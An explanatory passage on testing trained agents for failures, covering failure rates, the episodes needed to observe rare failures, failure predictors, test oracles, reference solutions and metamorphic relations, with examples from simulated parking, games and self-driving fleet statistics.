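# Resilience testing of decision-making agents: what it covers, how it is done and how it differs from benchmarking

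## What resilience testing of decision-making agents means

Resilience testing of decision-making agents is the search for situations in which a trained agent fails. The agent may be a driving system, a robot controller or a language model that uses software tools to complete tasks. A benchmark, by contrast, gives an average score over a fixed set of tasks, and an agent with an excellent average can still fail badly in a few situations that those tasks leave out. Testers do most of the searching in simulation because real crashes are dangerous.

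The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the leading AI companies emphasize different things. For OpenAI, an agent completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while for Anthropic it is a system in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. For testing, it is enough to define an agent as anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, where each action affects what it faces next. Most of the difficulty comes from this effect on later situations, because a small misjudgement early on can lead to a failure much later, through a sequence of events that nobody thought to check.

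### The parts of a test

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests the controller of a simulated car that had learned by trial and error to drive into a given slot without hitting the parked cars around it. The trained controller is the agent under test. Its policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action, such as a steering command. A scenario is whatever the tester sets for one test, here 24 numbers that fix the target slot, the car's starting position and heading, and which slots already have cars in them. An episode is one run, which lasts until the car parks, fails or runs out of time. The test oracle is the rule that decides whether an episode counts as a failure. Here, the agent fails if the car collides or does not park.

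The usual mathematical model for all this is the Markov decision process. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build it from five parts:

- the states *S*, which are all the possible arrangements of the car and its surroundings;
- the actions *A* open to the agent;
- the transition rule *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
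- the reward *R*(*s*, *a*), a score for each action, which training tries to make as large as possible in total over an episode;
- the policy *π*(*a* | *s*), the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces many of these agents, changes the policy to raise the reward, while resilience testing holds the policy fixed and changes the scenario. A lower reward does not necessarily mean failure. For example, a car that parks after a clumsy detour may earn less reward but still passes the test.

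Researchers differ on how much the tester may change. Lin and colleagues allow changes only to the starting conditions and don't intervene once the agent has acted. Others also allow disturbances during the episode, such as a pedestrian stepping out behind the car, in which case the scenario includes the whole schedule of disturbances.

Chance makes it harder to judge an agent, because the same scenario can end well on one run and badly on the next. The method in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this randomness. Each test case contains a starting state and the key that determines all the simulator's random choices, and the policy always takes its most likely action, so every test case has one result. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, keep the randomness and give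 each scenario *s* a probability of failure *f*(*s*).

The operating distribution *p*(*s*) describes how often each scenario would occur in ordinary use. Together the two quantities give the failure rate, the probability that the agent fails in a scenario drawn from that distribution:

failure rate = sum over all scenarios of *p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*)

A failure rate applies to one version of an agent and one operating distribution, and a percentage reported without both is hard to use. Other percentages are easy to mistake for a failure rate. The parking agent's log, for example, holds 5,099 episodes with 132 failures, or 2.6%, but it comes from training, when the agent was still changing. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 of the logged scenarios with the finished agent, 71 former failures passed, 20 former passes failed, and the share of failures fell to 1.4%. Even 1.4% is not yet a failure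 rate for real car parks, because a program generated the layouts and nobody measured how drivers actually arrive.

### One activity, several names

Resilience testing has no settled name. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "policy testing", and Lin and colleagues write of "failure-based testing". Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prefer "safety validation", with "falsification" for the narrower task of finding a failure. "Adaptive stress testing" and "adversarial evaluation" both appear in the titles of driving studies that Yang and colleagues cite. Readers can mostly treat these terms as names for the same activity, except for "verification", which Corso and colleagues reserve for proving that a system meets its requirements. Such a proof requires a system simple enough to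 reason about mathematically. Large neural networks are usually too complex for this, so testers treat them as black boxes, choosing the inputs and observing the outputs without examining the internals.

The names vary because the methods come from several fields. Software testing supplied the test case and the oracle. It also supplied techniques such as genetic search and mutation testing, in which the tester plants faults to see whether the tests catch them. *FairTest* (2026) lists both techniques as already in use on reinforcement-learning agents. The statistics of rare events supplied importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then reweights the results to correct for this. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), it has drawn particular attention in autonomous driving and aircraft collision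 avoidance. Aviation and vehicle engineers contributed urgent cases and exact definitions of failure. In one example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. Reinforcement learning supplied many of the agents and a way to train opponents against them. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings methods from several of these fields into one framework.

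### Two meanings of "resilience"

In engineering, resilience is a property of the thing under test. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists about ten definitions, and the most common one includes the ability to "withstand and recover rapidly from disruption". Many authors now use different names for withstanding and recovering. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), a study of agents that advise power-grid operators, uses "robustness" for keeping up performance under a disturbance and "resilience" for preparing for it, adapting to it and, above all, recovering quickly. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses "resilience" for the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event, but also calls a system resilient if it can withstand the event.

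The distinction matters because an agent can have one ability without the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both cases in teams of trained agents. Some policies recover well from a disturbed starting state but fail under persistent noise or an outside force. Others cope with constant noise but cannot recover from an unusual start, often because training rarely included one. In the car park, one car straightens itself after a shove but hits its neighbour every time its camera is slightly miscalibrated. Another can park all day with a bad camera but gets stuck when a shove leaves it diagonal across the lane. A tester who only adds camera noise would approve the second car. To catch its weakness, the tester needs to measure recovery, for example by the extra work an agent needs to get back to acceptable performance,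 which *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) calls recovery cost.

The EU's AI Act also uses the engineering sense, requiring high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies (European Commission, *Article 15*). Tjhay and colleagues object that the Act provides no method for measuring this. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

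Yang and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "intelligent resilience testing" in December 2025, use "resilience" to describe the test rather than the agent. Testers often prepare dangerous scenarios with the help of a stand-in agent, and those scenarios then work poorly on an agent with a different design. Yang and colleagues propose a method that adjusts to each agent it tests, using the results as they come in. A test can be resilient in this sense even if the agent is fragile. Their experiments count failures and score predictions of failure, but they do not measure how an agent recovers. Readers of a "resilience test report" therefore need to know early which sense its writers meant. From here on, resilience testing covers both testing whether agents withstand and recover from trouble and building tests that carry over from one agent to another.

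### Three tasks with three different outputs

Corso and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. An invented car park with only five layouts shows how the tasks differ. Each layout gives the same result every time.

| Layout | Share of ordinary use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbouring cars | 60% | parks |
| One neighbouring car | 30% | parks |
| Two neighbours, straight approach | 8% | parks |
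| Two neighbours, angled approach | 1.5% | hits a car |
| Two neighbours, start facing a wall | 0.5% | never parks |

*Falsification* looks for any scenario in which the agent fails. Either the angled approach or the start facing a wall is enough. The output is the scenario and a recording of what happened, so an engineer can replay the failure and try to fix it.

*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing scenario with the highest *p*(*s*). Only the angled approach meets this criterion. The analysis again outputs a scenario, along with its likelihood, and suggests which failure the agent's users would probably encounter first.

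*Failure probability estimation* is used to find the failure rate, which is 1.5% + 0.5% = 2%. In practice, the result has a margin of error. It need not include an explanation of what goes wrong, but a regulator or an insurer would want to see it, and Corso and colleagues single it out as important for acceptance and certification.

When each scenario has 24 numbers, nobody can fill in a table like this one, and the tasks differ even more. Suppose a search runs the agent 1,000 times and finds 40 failures. Dividing 40 by 1,000 does not give the failure rate, because the search targeted scenarios where failure seemed likely. The 40 failures also don't show how many kinds of failure exist. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* notes that common falsification methods usually cover a limited part of the failure space. Similarly, a "most likely failure" is only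 the most likely one found so far. A failure rate of 2% can seem reassuring even when half the failures are serious. The hardest result to interpret is a search that finds no failures. Corso and colleagues let a system count as safe when adequate exploration finds no failure, so the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as adequate.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still makes this division and notes that falsification does not formally prove a system correct, however long it runs.

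### Scoring a failure predictor

Running the agent is often the slowest part of testing. A single simulator run can take tens of seconds, as Xu and colleagues note, and the number of possible scenarios is practically endless. Many testing methods therefore use a failure predictor, a model that estimates how likely the agent is to fail in a test before it is run. The tester then uses the available time to run the scenarios that the model rates most likely to produce a failure.

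Plain accuracy is a bad way to judge such a model. On the parking log, a predictor that always answers "pass" is right 97.4% of the time and finds nothing. Precision and recall are better suited to rare failures:

- precision = the share of the scenarios flagged as failures that really are failures;
- recall = the share of all the real failures that the predictor flagged.

Suppose three of ten scenarios make the agent fail. A predictor ranks the ten from most to least likely to fail, and the real failures land in places 1, 3 and 7. If the tester has time for only four runs and uses the top four scenarios, two of them fail. Precision is 2/4 = 0.5 and recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. Running the top seven catches every failure, which raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 3/7, or about 0.43. The tester sees precision day to day, since it is the share of runs that end in failure. Recall is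 harder to measure because it depends on knowing about the failures the predictor missed. To measure it, Yang and colleagues separately collected 200,000 test results from the agent.

Average precision summarizes the whole ranking in one number, without requiring a cut-off. It is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a real failure appears. In the example, these values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/7, and their mean is about 0.70. A perfect ranking, with all the failures at the top, scores 1. Average precision is closely related to the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Xu and colleagues report this area.

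These scores mean little without knowing what a random ranking would score. Over a large set of scenarios, a random ranking scores about the share of failures in the set. On the parking log, the best predictor that Xu and colleagues tried scored 0.156 out of a possible 1, six times the 0.026 expected from random ranking. In small sets, random rankings average more than the share of failures. In the example with ten scenarios, they average 0.45 even though the share of failures is 0.30, so the predictor's 0.70 is a much smaller improvement over chance than the share of failures would suggest.

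## Deciding whether a benchmark is enough

A failure search takes work, including training a failure predictor, so a tester should first check whether an ordinary benchmark would answer the question, as it often would. The choice depends largely on how rare the failures are, and a tester can use simple arithmetic to work out when they are too rare for a benchmark to be informative.

### How the two methods differ

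*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and sorts them into six traditions. One is benchmarking, which rests on the idea that if every system faces the same conditions, any difference in the results comes from the systems. Another is safety evaluation, which includes failure search. It looks more often at the worst cases, and its usual aim is assurance, which means finding out when a system is reliable or setting an upper bound on how often it misbehaves.

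| | Benchmark | Failure search |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test cases, and when | The benchmark's makers, before they see the agent | The tester or a search program, during the test |
| Whether the cases depend on the agent | No, every agent gets the same ones | Usually, because earlier results guide later choices |
| Result | An average score | A set of failures that engineers can study |
| Comparing two agents | Easy if the conditions match | Unreliable, because each agent meets different cases |
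| What happens as agents improve | Scores bunch together near the top | Each new failure takes more episodes to find |

Benchmarks have other weaknesses. Burden and colleagues point out that public test cases can end up in training data, and that developers who repeatedly test on the same set start to optimize for it. An average score can also improve while the failures become more serious. Suppose one version of a parking agent fails in 2% of layouts, always by stopping before it has parked, and the next version fails in 1%, always by hitting a car. The score rises from 98% to 99% even though the new version is more dangerous.

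### How many episodes it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each random episode, and the episodes are independent. It passes one episode with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of failing at least once in a 1,000-episode test, so more than nine in ten such tests would give it a perfect score.

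To find out how many episodes would reveal a failure 95% of the time, set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for *n*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it gives about 30,000 episodes. At 30 seconds each, these would take a little over ten days on one computer.

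| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 episodes show a failure | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3 million |

Solving for *p* instead gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n* after *n* episodes without a failure. A test of 1,000 episodes without a failure therefore supports, at most, the claim that the rate is below 0.3%. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

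The bound holds only if the episodes are independent draws from the operating distribution. Many benchmarks don't meet this condition, because their makers design or select the tasks instead of sampling them from ordinary use. Passing all of 3,000 hand-picked parking layouts gives no bound for a real car park. Repeating the tasks doesn't help much either, because running 300 layouts ten times each still covers only 300 layouts. If neither the agent nor the simulator behaves randomly, the repeats add nothing.

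Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and then considers how much a clean result should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and the tester thinks the two rates equally likely. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the tester should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, that probability falls to about 7%. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures, but a clean score should change a tester's beliefs about rare ones very little.

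Rare failures also make agents hard to compare. If one agent fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks and another on 1 in 100,000, the second is ten times safer, but both will get a perfect score on a benchmark of 1,000 random tasks about 90% of the time. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues could not rank 36 of 50 simulated walking agents by random testing because none of the 36 had failed.

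Car makers use the same arithmetic. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 sets a test distance of −ln(*α*) divided by the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. Here *α* is the accepted risk of passing a car that is too dangerous, and with *α* = 0.05 the numerator is again about 3. The car passes if it covers the whole distance without any hazardous behaviour. If it fails, the testers cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because a second chance pushes the risk of passing a bad car above *α*. A test plan can allow for one failure from the start, but it then needs about 4.7/*p* episodes instead of 3/*p*.

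### Driving enough miles to show that a car is safe

The classic use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, treating each mile as one trial. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

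This is the most favourable case because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 failures. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures counted, so the number needed is (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

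| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

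The figure of 96 failures also applies to simulated agents. If an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, measuring its failure rate to within 20% takes about 960,000 random episodes. An agent that fails half as often needs twice as many episodes for the same precision. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone and would also need other methods, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios.

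Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, challenged estimates from RAND and others that billions of test miles are needed, and calculated that millions would usually be enough. The disagreement with RAND is smaller than it sounds, because Young tested fleets against a target of no fatal crashes, while the disputed RAND estimate is for showing a 20% improvement on human drivers. For a fleet without any deaths, Kalra and Paddock's RAND estimate is also in the millions. Young's method would still require 1.9 billion miles in Sweden, because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

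Ten years later, one fleet has driven far enough to test part of the calculation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That gap is far too large to be luck, but Waymo says the distance is still too short to compare fatal crashes separately. The total also combines many software versions, since splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Because the miles come from a service already open to the public, Waymo could not have used them to decide whether to open it. For that decision, it relies on a separate set of safety evaluations before each release.

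### What a failure search cannot give

When random testing would take too long, searching for failures is the obvious alternative, but it gives up some of what a benchmark provides.

The most important thing lost in a search is the failure rate, because the search deliberately favours dangerous scenarios. Importance weights can correct for this, but only if the tester knows how likely the search was to choose each scenario. That probability is often unavailable when a program searches by keeping the worst scenarios and altering them slightly. A tester who might later want a failure rate therefore needs to choose, before the first run, a search method that provides it.

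A search also cannot rank agents fairly when it tailors the tests to a particular agent. Suppose a search finds 40 scenarios in which agent A fails, and agent B fails in only 12 of them. This comparison favors B, because the search selected scenarios in which A fails and never looked for ones in which B fails. Running a separate search on B with the same number of episodes is fairer, but a lower count for B may still only mean that the search method works less well on B.

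The same problem affects language models. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, often produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable. Kaur adds that the rate depends on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model, so changing either can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

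A search that finds no failures does not prove that an agent is safe. Corso and colleagues note that ruling out every failure in a black box could take an impossibly large number of runs. The value of an empty result depends on how often the search finds failures when they exist. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign finds a failure in 90% of cases when the system is unsafe and in 10% when its risk is acceptable. An empty result is then nine times as likely for the acceptable system, which makes it strong evidence. If the campaign finds a failure 90% of the time in both systems, an empty result does not help the tester tell them apart. Testers seldom know these percentages, but they can get a rough idea by running the same search on agents with known faults. Without some such check, a report of an empty search is hard to interpret.

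### Tests that combine features of both

A tester can sometimes combine benchmarking and resilience testing by adding disturbances to a fixed set of tasks. For example, every parking agent could face the same 200 layouts, first under normal conditions, then with a tilted camera, and then with slow brakes. The drop in score measures robustness, and the agents remain comparable because they all face the same conditions. Some reliability benchmarks for language-model agents do this with faulty tools. But somebody has to think of the disturbances in advance, so the tests are likely to miss unexpected failures.

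Another option is to generate new tasks for each agent from a fixed distribution. Memorizing answers then doesn't help, and average scores are still comparable if there are enough tasks to even out random differences between the sets. Rare failures remain just as rare, however, so the 3/*p* rule still applies.

Testers can also build a fixed set of situations from past accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its own software in the simulated situations. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a test concentrates on dangerous situations without depending on the agent, but it covers only the mistakes that people make, and a self-driving car may have trouble in places where human drivers have none.

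In *STRESSEVAL*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from an AI model's failures. It tests question answering, so it does not show how an agent would behave over a long episode, but the method is a clear example of turning a failure search into a benchmark. They began with 4,100 questions from existing benchmarks and collected the 449 that the language model GPT-5.2 got wrong. They then had GPT-5.2 analyse each mistake, recording the step at which the reasoning went wrong and the feature of the question that caused the error. In one example, the question asks which of two plans costs less per month, and a model compares a monthly price with a yearly one without converting them.

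The next step was to write new questions with the same difficulty. If the original mistake came from a missing fact, the new question depended on the same fact. If it came from bad reasoning, the new question used the same trap in an invented world, where remembered facts would not help. Two automated reviewers then removed questions that had no clear answer or had lost the intended difficulty, leaving 1,929.

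GPT-5.2 had answered about 89% of the original questions correctly but scored only 34.3% on the new set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37.4%. When Chen and colleagues left out the analysis of each mistake, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 68.9% on the text questions instead of 14.8%, because the new questions no longer targeted a specific weakness.

Every question derives from one of GPT-5.2's mistakes, so the score of 34.3% does not estimate how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use. The ranking also needs careful interpretation, because the other models faced questions designed around GPT-5.2's mistakes and their own weaknesses may have gone untested. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by generating questions with several other models, and the rankings stayed largely the same. However, Gemini 3 did particularly well on questions generated by Gemini 2.5,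 so the choice of generator can favour a related model.

Any benchmark made from old failures also loses value as developers fix them. An agent can learn to handle every recorded failure and still have others, as Uesato and colleagues found with one of their walking agents. Reusable test suites are meant to depend less on a single agent, but testers still need to search for new failures from time to time.

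### A rule for choosing

The choice comes down to the question asked, the cost of a failure and the expected failure rate. They are easiest to consider in this order:

1. If the question is which agent does ordinary work best, use a benchmark and give every agent the same tasks under the same conditions. If the question is how an agent fails or how often, continue.
2. Run about 300 random episodes from the operating distribution. If several fail, there is no need for a search yet, because random testing already supplies failures to study and repair. If none fail, the failure rate is probably below 1%.
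3. Use the cost of a failure to set the highest acceptable failure rate, *p*. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then not worth deploying if it crashes more than once in 100 million miles.
4. Work out 3/*p*. If that many random episodes are affordable, run them. If they are not, search for failures, and choose a method with importance weights if someone needs a failure rate.

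When a failure would be serious, it makes sense to use both benchmarking and resilience testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends pairing red teaming with ordinary testing.

Suppose a car park handles 2,000 automated parkings a day, and the owner accepts one scratched bumper every five days, or one in 10,000 parkings. Checking this takes 30,000 random episodes, or about ten days on one computer at 30 seconds each. If the owner also accepts at most one injured pedestrian in ten years, that limit is one in 7.3 million parkings, and checking it takes about 22 million episodes. That would take one computer 21 years, or a hundred computers 11 weeks, and every new version of the agent would need the whole test again. Random testing is therefore enough for scratched bumpers, but the tester should search deliberately for situations in which the agent injures a pedestrian.

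## Defining the scenarios and what counts as a failure

Before searching for situations in which a parking agent injures a pedestrian, the tester has to decide what the search may change, by how much, and which outcomes count as failures. If these definitions are too loose, the results will be useless. For example, a search that may place a pedestrian half a metre in front of a moving car will soon find many collisions that no driver could have avoided.

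### What the tester can vary

The simplest choice is to vary only the starting conditions. As Lin and colleagues stress, these are settings of the environment, not the agent's input. For example, the tester chooses where a car starts, and the agent then receives the view from the car's camera.

Varying only the starting conditions can still create an enormous number of scenarios to search. Kang, You and colleagues compared search methods on three simulated tasks in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026). In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, they varied one number, the starting position. They varied 15 numbers in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, and 63 in a city-driving task in the simulator CARLA, including numbers for the route, the weather and the other vehicles. Trying every combination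 of ten values per number would take 10 episodes in MountainCar, 10^15 in BipedalWalker and 10^63 in CARLA.

A tester can also change the physics, the agent's observations or the other actors, either at the start of an episode or during it. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this. Most reinforcement learning simulators have a "reset" function, which starts an episode, and a "step" function, which carries out one action. Gimitest wraps both so that the tester's own code runs before and after each call.

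| What the tester alters | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A push on a spacecraft as it begins to land |
| Environment parameters | Gravity, the mass of a cart, the length of a pole |
| Observations | An altitude reading that is too high |
| Other actors | The column in which an opponent drops the first disc in Connect Four |
| Conditions during the episode | A wind that starts halfway through the landing |

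For the spacecraft, Gross and colleagues kept the landscape fixed and varied only the initial push, from −1,000 to 1,000 along each of two axes, so they could plot every test on a flat map. In random tests, the agent was especially unsafe when the push sent it down and to the right, while two guided searches found separate clusters of failures. Gimitest also logs each observation and action so the tester can look for patterns afterwards. It cannot yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with outside simulators such as CARLA, where slow episodes make parallel runs most useful.

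### Keeping scenarios realistic

Testers usually keep a search realistic by giving each number an allowed range. They also need rules that link the numbers, such as a minimum gap between cars, because two parked cars can each be in an allowed position and still overlap. Sometimes it is easier to keep a number fixed. Kang and colleagues fixed the starting speed in MountainCar because varying it could create invalid starts.

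A scenario can also satisfy every rule and still be extremely unlikely. Suppose five independent conditions, such as camera tilt and tyre wear, each take a value from the most extreme 5% of what occurs in use. All five are that extreme at once in 0.05^5 of cases, or about one in 3.2 million. In a car park with 2,000 parkings a day, that happens about once every four years. The tester can ignore such a scenario if it leads to a scratched bumper, but not if it leads to an injured pedestrian and the owner accepts only one injury in ten years.

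If the limits are too narrow, the test will miss failures that happen in ordinary use. Suppose the search tilts the camera by at most two degrees, but worn brackets let real cameras sag by five. The test will miss any failure that occurs only between two and five degrees, and the results won't show that this range went untested. Each limit needs a reason that somebody can check, preferably a measurement from ordinary use.

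### How much access the tester has

A company that buys an agent from someone else normally has only black-box access to it. A tester who also has records of earlier episodes can use them to train a failure predictor or a second policy.

Attacks can be more precise when testers have access to the agent's neural network. Gross and colleagues attacked a MountainCar agent using the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in its input. At each step, they used the gradients to look for a slight change in the observation that would make the agent choose a different action. Most of the changes that worked came at the start or while the car was gathering speed to leave the valley. The car may still reach the top after a different action, so a changed action is not necessarily a failure. Ordinary sensor faults are also much less targeted than these attacks.

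Some test oracles also require the tester to restart an episode from a chosen moment, which is easy in a video game but usually impossible with a real car.

### Crashes, broken rules and reward thresholds

The most common oracle checks the record of an episode against a fixed rule. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* writes it as

*O*(*x*, *π*) = *TC*(exec(*x*, *π*))

The record of running policy *π* in test case *x* is written exec(*x*, *π*), and the testing criterion *TC* assigns that record 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. In CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the agent usually counts as failing if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

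Such rules are clear and easy to apply, but they miss anything they don't cover. A rule that counts only crashes, for example, misses a car that passes within a centimetre of a child. Time limits also hide failures. Kang and colleagues count a fall by the walking robot only in the first 300 steps, so a robot that falls at step 301 passes. In their MountainCar task, a car that takes more than 200 steps to get out of the valley counts as a "crash", even without a collision.

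A reward threshold is useful when no single event marks a failure. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height and loses one point per step until it succeeds. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counted a total below −100 as a failure. The agent averaged −81, close to the threshold, and two hours of searching found about 1,184 failures. The same search found only 77 in CartPole. Part of that gap comes from where the threshold was set, so the counts do not show which agent was more reliable.

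Reward is also an imperfect guide to safety. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. Across all agents and training stages, the correlation between average reward and the frequency of safety failures was −0.7, so agents with higher rewards generally failed less. Among the less-trained agents, however, the safest earned the lowest reward, so a reward threshold would have rejected it first.

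### Reference solutions

A tester can derive test cases from a known solution to the task. Tappler and colleagues find one with a depth-first search, which tries an action, continues from the resulting state, and backs up to try another action whenever Mario dies. When the search reaches the end of the level, the actions it did not undo form the reference solution.

The points where the search had to backtrack are also useful. A bad state is one from which every policy ends in a safety violation with probability 1, such as Mario already falling into a pit. A boundary state is one where at least one action can lead to a bad state, but which is not itself bad. The edge of the pit is a boundary state because Mario can still jump.

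Because the same action can have different results, the search repeats each action. To see an outcome of probability *p* at least once with confidence *c*, it needs

log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*)

repetitions. For an outcome with a probability of 10% and a confidence of 90%, that comes to 22.

To test an agent, Tappler and colleagues replay the reference solution up to a boundary state and then let the agent play for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies. They run each test ten times, and they add tests that start slightly before or after the boundary state. They don't start the agent in bad states, where even a perfect player would lose.

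The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed in about 10% of the basic tests. The agent with the most available moves failed in about 38%. Starting a little earlier or later revealed failures that the basic tests had missed. The search for the reference solution took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster.

These percentages come from dangerous moments that the search selected, so they are not failure rates for ordinary play. The tests also follow a single route through the level, so an agent that takes another route may never reach those moments and may face dangers that the tests leave out. The method depends on first finding a solution by trial and error, which is much easier in a video game than on a crowded street.

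### Relations between two scenarios

Metamorphic testing compares two runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that calculates factorials. If it returns *r* for *n*!, it should return *r* × (*n* + 1) for (*n* + 1)!. If it doesn't, at least one of the two results is wrong.

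Testers can find failures by checking that an agent does no worse in an easier scenario than in a harder one. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues call scenario *s′* a relaxation of *s* if every solution for *s* also works for *s′*. Removing a parked car from a layout is a relaxation, because any manoeuvre that works with the car there also works without it. If the agent parks successfully in the original layout but crashes in the emptier one, it has failed in a scenario that is known to have a solution.

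Gross and colleagues used this idea on a CartPole agent, making scenarios easier by starting the pole closer to upright, and found more than 100 failures. However, starting closer to upright can sometimes make the scenario harder. A leaning pole may already be swinging back, and if it starts closer to upright at the same speed, it may swing too far the other way. In that case, the fault is in the relation, not the agent.

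Even a correct metamorphic relation detects only inconsistent behaviour. For example, a parking agent that never moves fails in both layouts and so satisfies the relation. Metamorphic testing therefore works best alongside a direct check for failures.

### Testing for sub-optimal behaviour

An agent can also succeed wastefully. Eniser and colleagues define a bug state as one in which the policy could earn more reward on average than it does. They look for such states with the same pairs of scenarios. If *s′* is a relaxation of *s*, the policy's expected reward from *s′* should be at least as high as from *s*. If it is lower, *s′* is a bug state.

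They cannot calculate expected rewards exactly, so they run the policy *N* times from each state and pair up the runs. They report a bug only if the easier state earns less in all *N* pairs. If the two states are equally good and ties never occur, this happens by chance with probability 1/2^*N*. With *N* = 5, a pool of 1,000 such pairs of states would give about 31 false alarms, and with *N* = 10 about one. But a higher *N* makes the test miss more real bugs. If the easier state does worse in 80% of paired runs, a test with *N* = 10 will report the bug only 11% of the time.

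The test also misses a policy that wastes the same amount of effort in both states. It is most useful for finding gaps in training, and Eniser and colleagues feed the bug states it finds back into training.

### Scenarios that no agent could pass

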